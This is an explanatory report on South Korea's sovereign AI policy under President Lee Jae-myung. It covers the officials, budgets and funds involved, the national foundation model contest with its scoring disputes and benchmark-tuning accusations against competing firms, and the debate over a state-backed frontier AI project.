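# South Korea's "AI G3" goal and sovereign AI policy under Lee Jae-myung

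## The goal, the people and the money

South Korea's government wants the country to rank among the world's top three powers in artificial intelligence, a goal usually shortened to "AI G3", on the pattern of the G7. In practice it means third place after the United States and China. eNCA's *South Korea to triple AI spending, boost defence budget* names these as the two countries Lee Jae-myung hopes to join. Lee, of the centre-left Democratic Party, campaigned on the goal before the early presidential election of 3 June 2025, which was held after his predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and was removed from office. Lee also promised 100 trillion won of investment in AI, or about 73 billion dollars, though some trade pages give a figure ten times too high.

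Lee's policy also uses the term "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build, run and control itself, without depending on foreign companies. A country can meet only part of this definition. For example, a Korean hospital might run a Chinese open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that others can run and adapt it) on its own machines. No foreign company could then switch the model off, but Korea would not have built it. Lee's government wants AI to be built in Korea as well, above all a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks.

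Before Lee took office, the National Assembly had passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024. The law would not take effect until 22 January 2026, which left his government to fill in most of its details. South Korea also had Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which are among the world's largest makers of the memory chips that AI servers need. Several Korean firms were already training large language models. Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, had HyperCLOVA X, and the LG group had Exaone. In April 2025, Stanford University researchers included Exaone in a list of 20 notable AI models worldwide.

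### The people

On 15 June 2025, eleven days after taking office, Lee named Ha Jung-woo, then head of the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, as senior presidential secretary for AI. No earlier president had a senior secretary for AI. According to The Korea Times, the job covers the country's investments and policies for AI infrastructure, and its holder reports to the president's chief of staff for policy.

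Ha, born in 1977, took all his degrees in computer science at Seoul National University and joined Naver's research arm in 2015. He ran one of its AI laboratories from 2017 and another from 2020, and led the work on HyperCLOVA X. He had also led a team on a presidential committee for digital government. He spoke at so many seminars, sometimes more than 40 events in a month, that he had become something of a spokesman for the industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration*. In the same article, one person in the industry credited him with putting sovereign AI on the policy agenda. Ha had already proposed that the state obtain AI chips and pass them to Korean firms, which would release their language models openly in return. His new job covered the top-three goal, the 100 trillion won and a national AI computing centre.

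Lee nominated Bae Kyung-hoon, another researcher from industry, to head the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry). Bae, an electronic engineer a year older than Ha, had directed LG AI Research and led the development of Exaone. Around that time, he said that Korea could build better and cheaper AI than the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that giving up on a national foundation model would mean abandoning a strategic asset. But at a data centre ceremony in Ulsan in June 2025, he conceded that Korea could hardly match the big technology companies financially, and recommended specialised AI for fields such as biology and manufacturing. Bae has stayed in his post longer than Ha did. By June 2026 he was also deputy prime minister, and he still held both offices in December.

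Ha came from Naver and Bae from LG, and both companies had a direct interest in what the government would decide. In August 2025 the science ministry, by then under Bae, chose five consortia to build national models with state support. Naver Cloud and LG AI Research each led one, according to New Kerala's *S. Korean tech consortiums launch projects for homegrown AI models*. That overlap is enough to raise the question of conflicts of interest. The Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo from Naver and Bae Kyunghoon from LG Take the Lead* instead raised doubts about whether the two could command their organisations and whether a fixation on sovereign AI would lead them to neglect other things. The presidential office defended the choice of Ha on grounds of competence, which is a fair answer to doubts about ability but doesn't address the concern about former employers. Kang Hoon-sik, Lee's chief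 of staff, said the president believed the country would quickly become more competitive if an expert who understood the field had both authority and responsibility.

The government launched the National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September 2025, with Lee as chair, to coordinate the ministries. The committee finalized a national AI Action Plan in February 2026, then held no full meeting for more than eight months.

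During that pause Ha, one of the main architects of the administration's AI policy, left government after less than a year in the job and later came back. Leaders of the Democratic Party had pressed him to stand in a parliamentary by-election in his home city of Busan on 3 June 2026, because they wanted a well-known technocrat to face Han Dong-hoon. Han, a former justice minister, had once led the conservative People Power Party and was running as an independent after the party expelled him. *Han stages comeback with Busan parliamentary by-election victory* (Jane Han, 2026) reports that the presidential office was reluctant to let Ha go. Ha led the early polls but lost by 1,382 votes, with 41.26 percent to Han's 42.96 percent.

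By November 2026 Ha was back, this time as the committee's standing vice chair. On 6 November he led his first full meeting, which about 60 government and private members attended. In *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, the Electronic Times reporter 조 (2026) writes that the main decision was a framework that makes the AI Basic Act the reference point whenever a ministry drafts or amends a law touching on AI. Ha pointed to the 477 AI-related bills introduced in the current Assembly, more than four times the monthly rate of the previous one. He also said that the committee, now in its second year, should concentrate on results that citizens and companies can feel. It is hard to judge from outside whether he has as much influence in this post as he had in the presidential office.

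### The money

Korean announcements about AI spending mix different kinds of money. Headlines describe campaign promises, budget requests to the National Assembly, enacted budgets, loans that a fund expects to recover and companies' building plans all as trillions of won "for AI". Only the budget figures can usefully be compared from year to year, and even their scope changes for 2027.

In his budget speech of 4 November 2025, Lee asked for 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, up from 3.3 trillion won in the 2025 budget. The Asia Business Daily reported that 2.6 trillion won would go to introducing AI in industry, daily life and public services, and 7.5 trillion won to talent and infrastructure. Lee called it the country's first budget for the age of AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026*, critics saw a push for quantity, with few detailed plans,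 weak coordination between ministries, and projects that the government had exempted from preliminary review. The last complaint is the most serious, because the state uses preliminary reviews to check whether large projects are feasible before it commits money to them.

A year later, in his speech on the 2027 budget on 2 November 2026, Lee put 21.3 trillion won, about double the 2026 level, towards AI and three "mega-projects": semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI, which means AI in robots, vehicles and factory machines (최, 2026, *李, 첨단산업 성장 시대 연다…반도체·AI '21.3조' R&D '39.5조' 투자*, Electronic Times). Because this total includes semiconductors, it is a poor measure of AI spending alone. The science ministry's own request allows a better estimate. The ministry asked for 9.42 trillion won for AI, 84.3 percent more than in 2026. The request makes up 57 percent of all government spending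 on AI (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, iNews24). Total government spending on AI would then be roughly 16.5 trillion won, a little over 60 percent more than the 10.1 trillion won proposed for 2026.

The ministry's request also shows how far the emphasis has moved towards models. About 5.6 trillion won, well over half of the request, is for obtaining world-class models and the technology behind them. Of this, 3.85 trillion won would buy 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models) of Nvidia's Vera Rubin class, and 800 billion won would pay for about a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of high-quality training data. Together with 25 billion won for training specialists, these items add up to almost exactly the 4.7 trillion won proposed for the frontier AI project, a separate programme due to start in March 2027. Another 250 billion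 won would give the public free use of chatbots and agents running on Korean models, with capacity for ten million users a day.

The memory chip boom makes budgets of this size possible. Jun (2026), in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips to break low-growth cycle*, notes that the government planned to raise total spending by 12.8 percent and still expected its deficit to narrow to 0.1 percent of GDP, thanks to higher corporate and income tax receipts. Lee argued that Korea faced a choice between long stagnation and a rebound in its potential growth, and that spending the windfall on new industries would enlarge the economy and leave the state with more fiscal room later. The People Power Party wanted to use the excess revenue to pay down government debt. The main dispute was over a proposed Future Fund of 162.3 trillion won, which would put the extra tax revenue from chips into new industries and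 regional development. The opposition's caution has some merit, because the memory chip business is cyclical and a programme that needs new GPUs every few years will keep costing money after a boom ends.

The two parties reached a deal on 2 December 2026, the legal deadline, and the Assembly passed an 825 trillion won budget for 2027 by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. According to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026), the deal allows the Future Fund to go ahead, but the government may change the fund's spending by only up to 20 percent without parliamentary approval, rather than 30 percent. The state may also use any surplus to redeem bonds. The fund's spending programmes were cut from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won.

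The Assembly may not have approved the 21.3 trillion won as Lee requested it. Oh (2026) reports in *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living* that members cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's plan and added 10.3 trillion won elsewhere. Some of these changes will be hard for outsiders to trace. The iNews24 reporter 조 (2026) writes in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* that the small Rebuilding Korea Party complained that disputed items had gone to an informal subcommittee that keeps no transcript. The Assembly did approve 4.0 trillion won for AI within the 2027 research and development budget, according to 정 (2026) in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*, also from iNews24. That budget totals 39.4 trillion won, only about 75 billion won below the request. The 4.0 trillion won covers only research, so it is not the total for AI.

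Outside the budget, the government directs money through the Public Growth Fund, a 150 trillion won pool of state and private money launched in late 2025. The fund is to support seven projects over five years, including AI, batteries and biotechnology. Through November 2026 it had provided over 8 trillion won in direct investment and financial support to AI-related firms, and the financial regulator expects it to provide over 10 trillion won more in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). The fund takes stakes and extends finance rather than giving grants, so it can get its money back or lose it.

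The largest sums are for the mega-projects, which Lee presented on 29 June 2026 with the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group beside him. Theresia (2026), in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*, an article on the presidential office's website, puts their cost at 1,558 trillion won, nearly twice the national budget for 2027. Four memory chip plants in the south-western Honam region account for 800 trillion won of it. Companies including SK, GS and Naver plan to invest a further 550 trillion won in data centres in the provinces, with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in the first phase. The state is mostly offering quick permits, land, power and water rather than money, along with a preference for Korean AI chips and software in the new centres. The plan also calls for Korea to lead the world in physical AI by 2030. The investments are still only intentions,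 and the companies can slow down or stop if demand for chips weakens.

| Kind of money | What it covers | Trillion won | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign pledge | AI investment promised in 2025 | 100 | The Asia Business Daily |
| Enacted budget | AI, 2025 | 3.3 | The Asia Business Daily |
| Budget proposal | AI, 2026 | 10.1 | The Asia Business Daily |
| Budget proposal | AI and the three mega-projects, chips included, 2027 | 21.3 | 최 |
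| Budget proposal | AI alone, 2027 | about 16.5 | Calculated from 서 |
| Enacted budget | AI research and development only, 2027 | 4.0 | 정 |
| Loans and investments | Public Growth Fund, all sectors, over five years | 150 | The Korea Herald |
| Loans and investments | The fund's support for AI-related firms through November 2026 | over 8 | The Korea Herald |
| Private spending, planned | Data centres | 550 | Theresia |
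| Public and private spending, planned | All three mega-projects, data centres included | 1,558 | Theresia |

Whether Lee is keeping his promise of 100 trillion won depends on what is counted. His first two budgets, as he proposed them, contain just under 27 trillion won for AI in the narrower sense. Including the money that the Public Growth Fund has provided and plans to provide in 2027 brings the total to about 45 trillion won, some of which the fund hopes to recover. If the companies' data centre plans are also included, the total is more than five times the pledge, but the state neither raises nor controls most of that money.

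GPUs should be the easiest part of the programme for an outsider to check, because they can be counted. In November 2025 the government planned to buy 15,000 more, which would bring the state's stock to 35,000 earlier than scheduled. *Lee Unveils 728 Trillion-Won 2026 Budget to Launch South Korea’s AI Era*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reported both that plan and Nvidia's, announced that autumn, to supply 260,000 chips to Korean firms and the government together. Both figures are promises, and neither Nvidia nor the government appears to have published a count of chips delivered by early December 2026, so outsiders can't say how many of the 260,000 have arrived. The 10,000 Vera Rubin-class chips in the 2027 request belong to a later plan and are priced at 385 million won each, which presumably includes the servers and networking around them.

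## The contest to build a national foundation model

Until the frontier AI project starts, the state's main attempt to get a foundation model built in Korea is the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, a contest the science ministry launched in June 2025 and known in Korea as Dokpamo. The ministry provides chips and data, tests the teams' models about every six months, and drops teams until two remain. The project's budget through 2027 is 530 billion won, according to Kim (2026) in *Despite Issuing a 6-Page Statement… The Government’s Response*. That is about a ninth of what the government has proposed for the frontier AI project.

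### Five teams and what they received

Fifteen teams applied. In July 2025 the ministry reviewed their documents and kept ten. It then heard presentations from those ten and chose five on 4 August. *Korea picks 5 top teams to lead national AI development* (Choi, 2025) lists the five teams eliminated after the presentations: Kakao, KT, KAIST, Konan Technology and the startup Motif Technologies. The winners' models were to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry planned to cut the five teams to four after a first evaluation in December and to two by 2027.

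Each winner led a consortium. The main partners and aims below come from the Korea Times article *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*.

| Leader | Main partners | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | Naver, the US-based startup Twelve Labs, Korean universities | An "omni" model, one system for many kinds of data and task, for the public and industry |
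| Upstage | The startups Nota, Lablup and Flitto | A model level with the world's best, and a lasting domestic AI ecosystem |
| SK Telecom | Krafton (games), 42dot (vehicle software), Rebellions (AI chips) | AI agents for everyone, and specialised agents for industry |
| NC AI | Korean universities, Lotte Innovate | A package of language models with 200 billion parameters |
| LG AI Research | LG Uplus, LG CNS, FuriosaAI (AI chips) | A model with both general and specialist abilities, and the services around it |

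Support differed from team to team. The Asia Business Daily reported that Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research would each get either 512 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs or 1,024 of the older H100s in 2025. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got none that year because the ministry had already picked them to rent out the GPUs the project used. All five shared data the ministry bought for 10 billion won and broadcast video worth another 20 billion, and each had 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. Only Upstage asked for help with staff, and the state agreed to cover the salaries and research costs of teams the company recruited abroad.

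In return, the teams proposed open-source policies that would let other companies use their models commercially. The ministry also praised them for aiming to build "from scratch", which means training their own models rather than starting from another developer's trained parameters.

### The "from scratch" dispute

The teams presented their first models in Seoul on 30 December 2025, and within days people in the industry were arguing about what "from scratch" allowed. A developer might borrow several parts of a large model. One is the architecture, the design of the network, which researchers publish and copy freely. Another is the parameters, the billions of numbers that the network acquires in training. A developer might also borrow the code that runs the finished model or, if the model handles pictures, the encoder, a smaller network that turns images into a form the language model can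 process. Critics claimed to have found Chinese work in three of the five entries.

The most serious accusation was against Upstage. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean startup Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, because some parameters in the two models looked almost identical. The next day Upstage held a public session and showed its training logs and intermediate versions of the model, which would be hard to produce if it had only adapted someone else's parameters. Ko apologised for publishing the claim without checking it enough. Critics also pointed to similarities between SK Telecom's A.X K1 and DeepSeek's models. SK Telecom replied that the similarities were in the code for running the model, and that it had trained the parameters itself.

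Naver Cloud acknowledged that its entry used a vision encoder, including the trained parameters, from Qwen 2.5, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver called this a strategic choice for compatibility with widely used technology and said that the core of the model was its own.

On 15 January the ministry passed LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It ruled that teams could use open-source designs but had to train the parameters themselves from scratch. Naver Cloud scored in the top four, but the ministry eliminated it for failing this originality requirement. NC AI was eliminated because its score was too low.

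According to Digital Today, Bae, the science minister, said the contest did not require 100 percent in-house technology, only core capabilities that Korea could "control and improve even in a crisis". The ministry's ruling doesn't quite match that standard, because Alibaba could not have switched off an encoder that Naver ran on its own machines, and Naver could have kept training it. The ruling is easier to defend as a rule that others can check, since they can tell from training logs whether a team began from blank parameters.

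### A late entrant

The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two, so it opened an extra call to fill the vacancy. Critics objected that it was changing the rules mid-contest. Motif was the first of the teams rejected in 2025 to announce that it would try again. It told The Asia Business Daily that the controversy over originality did not apply to it because it had its own architecture.

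On 20 February 2026 the ministry chose Motif's consortium over one led by Trillion Labs. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call*, officials were impressed that Motif had designed many core modules itself and had already built its own models for text, images and video. Its partners included KAIST, Seoul National University and the data company Crowdworks. Motif planned to build a language model with 300 billion parameters, then add vision and later the ability to control physical actions. It promised to release the weights, code and optimisation libraries. The ministry gave it 768 B200 GPUs, the same as the other teams, and let it work until the end of July, a month longer than the others. Motif still had a little over five months as a funded team, while its rivals had almost eleven.

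The others had been adding partners too. The Korea Times' *National AI model project race heats up* describes LG bringing in Elice, an AI infrastructure company, to sell its model to companies and public agencies, while Upstage added a chip startup and a robotics startup. These partners would help put the models to use, which counted for many of the points in the next evaluation.

### The second evaluation

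On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that LG AI Research (K-EXAONE 2.0), SK Telecom (A.X K2) and Upstage (Solar Open2) had advanced and that Motif (Motif 3) was out. The American research group Epoch AI had listed all four models as notable, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) in The Korea Times.

Benchmarks counted for 40 of the evaluation's 100 points. Of these, 25 came from the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 15 came from tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, in fields such as mathematics, Korean and safety. Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 points for each team's strategy, results and likely contribution to the country, and checked that each model met a minimum standard of originality. Users awarded the last 25 points, with 15 from a panel of 49 heads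 of AI startups and 10 from a public panel. The ministry drew 200 people at random from about 1,400 applicants for the public panel, and 185 took part.

The ministry initially published only the four teams' average scores and the gaps between first and last place. The averages were 22.5 points on benchmarks, 28.8 from experts and 17.6 from users, and the gaps were 4.0, 2.4 and 5.0 points respectively. It released every team's scores on 27 August, and *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) lists them all.

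| Part of the evaluation (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, before conversion | 35.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 47.4 |
| Artificial Analysis index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA tests (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Startup heads (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public panel (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
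| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

### How the best benchmark score lost

Motif 3's index score of 47 put the company tenth among developers worldwide and first outside the United States and China. Upstage had 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. The ministry did not explain how it had converted these scores into points when it announced the result, but scores released later show that each team's points equal its index score divided by four, so an index score of 100 would earn the full 25 points. Motif's lead of 16 over LG was therefore worth only 4 points. Kim (2026) writes in *National AI Team Fails at ‘Point Allocation Design’* that even top models struggled to pass 50 on the index at the time. About half of the 25 points were therefore out of reach, and the teams ended up close together.

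The teams' scores varied more on the user panels, which rated each model from 1 to 5. The startup heads gave SK Telecom an average of 3.9 and Motif 2.8, and the public gave LG 3.8 and Motif 2.9. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, which took the last available place in the next round. Motif scored 4.1 points more than LG on the index, but 0.1 less on the NIA tests, 2.4 less with the experts, 2.9 less with the startup heads and 1.9 less with the public.

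Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, told reporters that the gaps were too small to call any part of the evaluation decisive, and that the public panel had not changed the outcome (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, iNews24). He was right about the public panel, since Motif would still have come last without it. But without both user panels, Motif would have come second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have come last. LG would also have been eliminated, with Motif third, if the ministry had converted the index scores by giving the best one the full 25 points and scaling the others in proportion.

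Kim asks what the contest is for, without calling the elimination unfair. If the aim is a world-class model, it seems odd to let usability outweigh performance, and one expert quoted by Kim says that anyone who mainly wants usability could use an existing open-weight model. The startup heads also tried the models on websites supplied by the teams, so their ratings covered the service as well as the model. That probably hurt Motif, which has about 30 people and competed with companies that have millions of customers. The expert judges were also partly rating reach. Park (2026), in *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, points out that they praised Upstage for putting its model into the web portal Daum and for working with FuriosaAI's chips, neither of which measures the model's capability.

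The case for the ministry's weighting is that the state is paying for models that Korean companies and agencies will use, and a high score on a foreign firm's index doesn't guarantee that they will. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI institute, argues that a sovereign model has to suit Korea's language, culture, factories and security needs. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use such an index only as a pass mark or give it 20 to 30 percent of the weight, because otherwise the national budget would be spent on optimizing for a foreign leaderboard. The ministry's 25 points were already within that range. But he also wants usability measured in reproducible figures, such as response time and running cost, which the user panels did not provide. Both proposals appear in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, an iNews24 survey of academics and people in the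 industry.

### Motif's objection

Motif accepted the result at first but reversed its position nine days later, as 유 (2026) recounts in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*. In a six-page objection on 27 August, it asked for the detailed scores, the conversion formula and the experts' criteria. It also asked whether the user panels had known whose model they were testing, since a famous name might have swayed them, and what the experts had done with its answers to their questions about foreign shareholders with voting rights. Motif did not ask to be reinstated and said it would stay out of the third round whatever happened.

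The ministry replied that the weights reflected the purpose of the project. After the first evaluation, it had raised the experts' points for usability from 10 to 15, and it said the teams had agreed to the criteria before testing began. The Korea Times article *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) also quotes Bae doubting, on the day of the objection, whether the evaluation system was still valid when AI trends change every three to six months. That evening, the ministry published all the scores with the other teams' consent.

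On 10 September the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which handles appeals, told Motif that it had dismissed the company's objection. The notice gave no reasons, and the ministry said it would explain them to Motif separately, according to 김 (2026) in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*. The scores published by then covered much of what Motif had asked about, but neither they nor the notice showed whether the panels had tested the models blind or whether foreign shareholdings had affected the experts' marks.

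### Were the models tuned to the tests?

*이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) reports that rival companies in the contest accused Motif of attacking the evaluation without answering suspicions about its own model. The wider accusation was "benchmaxing", which means training a model to do well on particular tests without making it better in general. It arose from claims that AfterQuery, an American data company, had approached the teams around a machine learning conference in Korea in July 2026 and offered data and methods that would raise their scores on specific benchmarks. Such an approach doesn't prove that any team accepted.

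The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to look into the accusation. The firm said it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry left the accusation out of the scoring. The finding is evidence against the model having memorised the test answers, but it can't rule out other forms of cheating. People in the industry told iNews24 that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's outputs and not its training data (서, 2026, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*). Motif's other results are also inconclusive. It led the index by ten points and came last on the NIA's tests, which is what tuning to the index would produce. But only 0.7 points separated first from last on the NIA's tests, which cover Korean, general knowledge and safety, while Motif's lead on the index owed much to agent and coding tasks.

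### The third evaluation

For the second half of 2026, the ministry raised its support to about 1,000 B200 GPUs per team, which cost an estimated 40 billion won to rent for six months. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026) describes the three teams' different plans for the round. LG argues that small models cannot close the gap with the global leaders and wants to keep scaling up. SK Telecom, whose A.X K2 already has 688 billion parameters, is focusing on results that other Korean companies can use. Upstage wants to reach the public through Daum and add more Asian languages.

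The ministry said it would agree on the criteria with the three teams rather than automatically keep the 40-35-25 split, and would use a "moving target", adjusting the goals as the technology changes. Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the ministry, said agents, difficult reasoning and coding had become prominent worldwide during the second evaluation (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*, iNews24). Some of the surviving teams want benchmarks to count for less, which is in their interest because all three scored below Motif on the index. Agreeing on the criteria with the teams makes it harder for them to justify complaints later, but it also gives them a say in how the state will judge them.

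*Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reported on 30 September that the government was reviewing whether to hold the third evaluation, although Bae said the project would continue. By 11 October the evaluation was going ahead, with two finalists due to be chosen in February 2027, a month before the frontier AI project is to start, according to the Korea Times reporter Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

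## Should Korea build its own leading models?

The planned frontier AI project would be much larger than the contest but has much the same purpose. Korean companies can already pay to use the best American models and download good Chinese ones for free. Whether the state should pay for Korean models as well depends on what they could do for the country that foreign ones can't.

### The case for a Korean model

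Ha Jung-woo considers foreign models valuable but thinks Korea must also secure its own because AI is a strategic industry, according to The Asia Business Daily. Bae Kyung-hoon has said that Korea needs a sovereign frontier model or it could become subordinate to other nations as the United States and China compete, The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) reports. A frontier model is one that performs at or near the best in the world. In late September 2026, Bae wrote on Facebook that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI "could become far wider than it is today", Nam reports.

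The worry about dependence became more concrete during 2026. When the ministry presented its plans to Lee in July, it linked the need for independent models to American controls on access to AI (정, 2026, *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다*). A Korean bank that relies on an American model could lose access if officials in Washington changed a rule. A domestic model would give the bank a fallback and Korean negotiators an alternative to point to. But a fallback only has to be good enough for essential work, while Bae's argument about the widening gap holds only if Korea gets near the frontier and stays there.

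Supporters also appeal to language and culture. Choi Byung-ho's view that a sovereign model must suit Korean conditions is typical. The contest didn't show whether Korean models serve Korean users better than foreign ones, because the ministry published test scores only for the Korean teams. Bae also argued in June 2025 that five or six notable Korean models would draw skilled people from around the world.

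### Specialised models or one large effort

Bae doesn't think industry always needs the largest models. In the same Facebook post, he called for AI "optimized for each field", with attention to cost, speed and security. A shipyard using AI to guide welding robots has little use for a model that can also draft contracts, and larger models generally cost more to run. Ko Byung-chul, a computer engineering professor at Keimyung University, wants Korea to build on what its chip, car, ship and battery makers know about production. Foreign laboratories would struggle to get that knowledge without the manufacturers' help. Ko proposes that universities and manufacturers test physical AI on real production lines, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*.

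Korea would still need a general model if it focused on specialised ones, because developers often make a specialised model by training a general one further on data from a single field. The general model could be a Korean one well short of the frontier, or a Chinese open-weight one if the buyer doesn't mind its origin. LG AI Research wants more than that, so it plans to keep scaling up.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, would put the money into one frontier effort (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). He credits the contest with advancing Korean technology. But once a Korean frontier model exists, he expects companies and public agencies to prefer it to the contest's models, and he doubts that the state should continue the contest merely to honour a policy. His argument assumes that the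 frontier effort succeeds and that its model is cheap enough for ordinary work. If the effort failed, Korea would have given up the contest, its less expensive alternative.

### Chips and foreign partnerships

Korea could also secure a role in AI by supplying what every developer needs and buying models from abroad. OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025) argues for something close to this, though OpenAI is an interested party because it sells models and has Samsung and SK as suppliers and partners in Stargate, its data centre programme. The paper recommends that Korea seek technological independence only in fields tied to national security and let businesses use foreign frontier models everywhere else. It calls partnership with leading foreign developers the most effective way to gain a competitive edge and cites OpenAI's agreements with Britain and Singapore as examples.

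OpenAI also cites a Bank of Korea projection that AI could raise Korea's total factor productivity by 3.2 percent and its GDP by up to 12.6 percent. The projection supports adopting AI quickly, but it is a reason to choose American models over Korean ones only where the American ones are better or cheaper.

Lee Jae-myung's government already follows part of this advice. On 24 July 2026, Lee announced the San Francisco AI Declaration to an audience including the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In it he pledged to make Korea a global AI production hub with an "irreplaceable" place in the supply chain, and a market that adopts AI faster than any other. According to *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026), his chief of staff for policy, Kim Yong-bum, said the same day that Korean and foreign companies had agreed to pursue joint projects, including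 a $950 billion semiconductor partnership. The partnership's stated value is more than 270 times what the state plans to put into the frontier AI project, but an agreement to pursue projects is not a firm order.

Memory chips give Korea some bargaining power whether or not it has a leading model. But using that power would hurt Korea, because it would have to restrict sales by the companies whose taxes are paying for its AI budget.

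### Can Korea keep up?

The ministry measures the contest's 95 percent target against the latest global models of the previous six months, so the target rises whenever foreign developers release something better (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). For example, if the best model scores 50 on a test, a Korean team needs 47.5. If the best score reaches 60 six months later, the team needs 57. A team that improved from 35 to 47.5 in that time would have met the old target but would be 9.5 points short of the new one.

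The surviving teams still had a long way to go in August 2026, judging by their Artificial Analysis scores. Upstage had 79 percent of the score of tenth-placed Motif, SK Telecom 74 percent and LG 65 percent. Top models were then struggling to pass 50. If that is used as a rough figure for the leaders, Motif was almost exactly at the 95 percent mark and the other three were between 62 and 75 percent.

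In July the ministry had promised to secure a model with roughly top-ten performance by the end of the year. Motif produced one within weeks, and both Lee and Bae cited its score as evidence of Korean competitiveness, according to 남 (2026), in *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*. The company now aims for the global top five with its next model, Motif 4, which it is developing outside the contest. The best evidence that a small Korean team can come close to the leaders therefore comes from a company the state no longer supports. That evidence is limited, since it rests on one index score and the suspicion remains that the model was tuned to the test.

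Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, no longer defends the 95 percent figure. He told reporters on 2 October that it was vague and that the ministry was working with experts on something more specific for the frontier AI project. He called it unrealistic to aim to match America's richest companies, but thought Korea could come close to the top Chinese open models. That aim is more credible, but it makes the project harder to justify on performance alone, since Korean companies can already download those Chinese models. The extra value would have to come from trust, control over future versions, or a fallback if Chinese developers stop publishing their parameters.

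### The frontier AI project

The ministry chose to buy a stake in this project instead of giving grants so that the public could share in any returns, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Most of the proposed 4.7 trillion won (about 3.5 billion dollars) would go to the Vera Rubin GPUs. The money is to come from the new Future Fund, which can lend and take stakes as well as make grants.

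The National Assembly left the plan largely intact when it passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The ministry now puts the amount for GPUs, data and talent at 4.6 trillion won (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*). The items in the September request add up to 4.675 trillion, so the small difference is probably due to rounding.

Companies would also have to contribute. Ryu spoke of private investment to match the state's contribution, which suggests about 5 trillion won. But at a parliamentary audit on 23 October, lawmakers and Bae discussed a 16 trillion won project, with 11 trillion from private investors (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*). Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party warned that the state might press companies to contribute, and that a firm with so much capital would amount to a monopoly for a favoured few.

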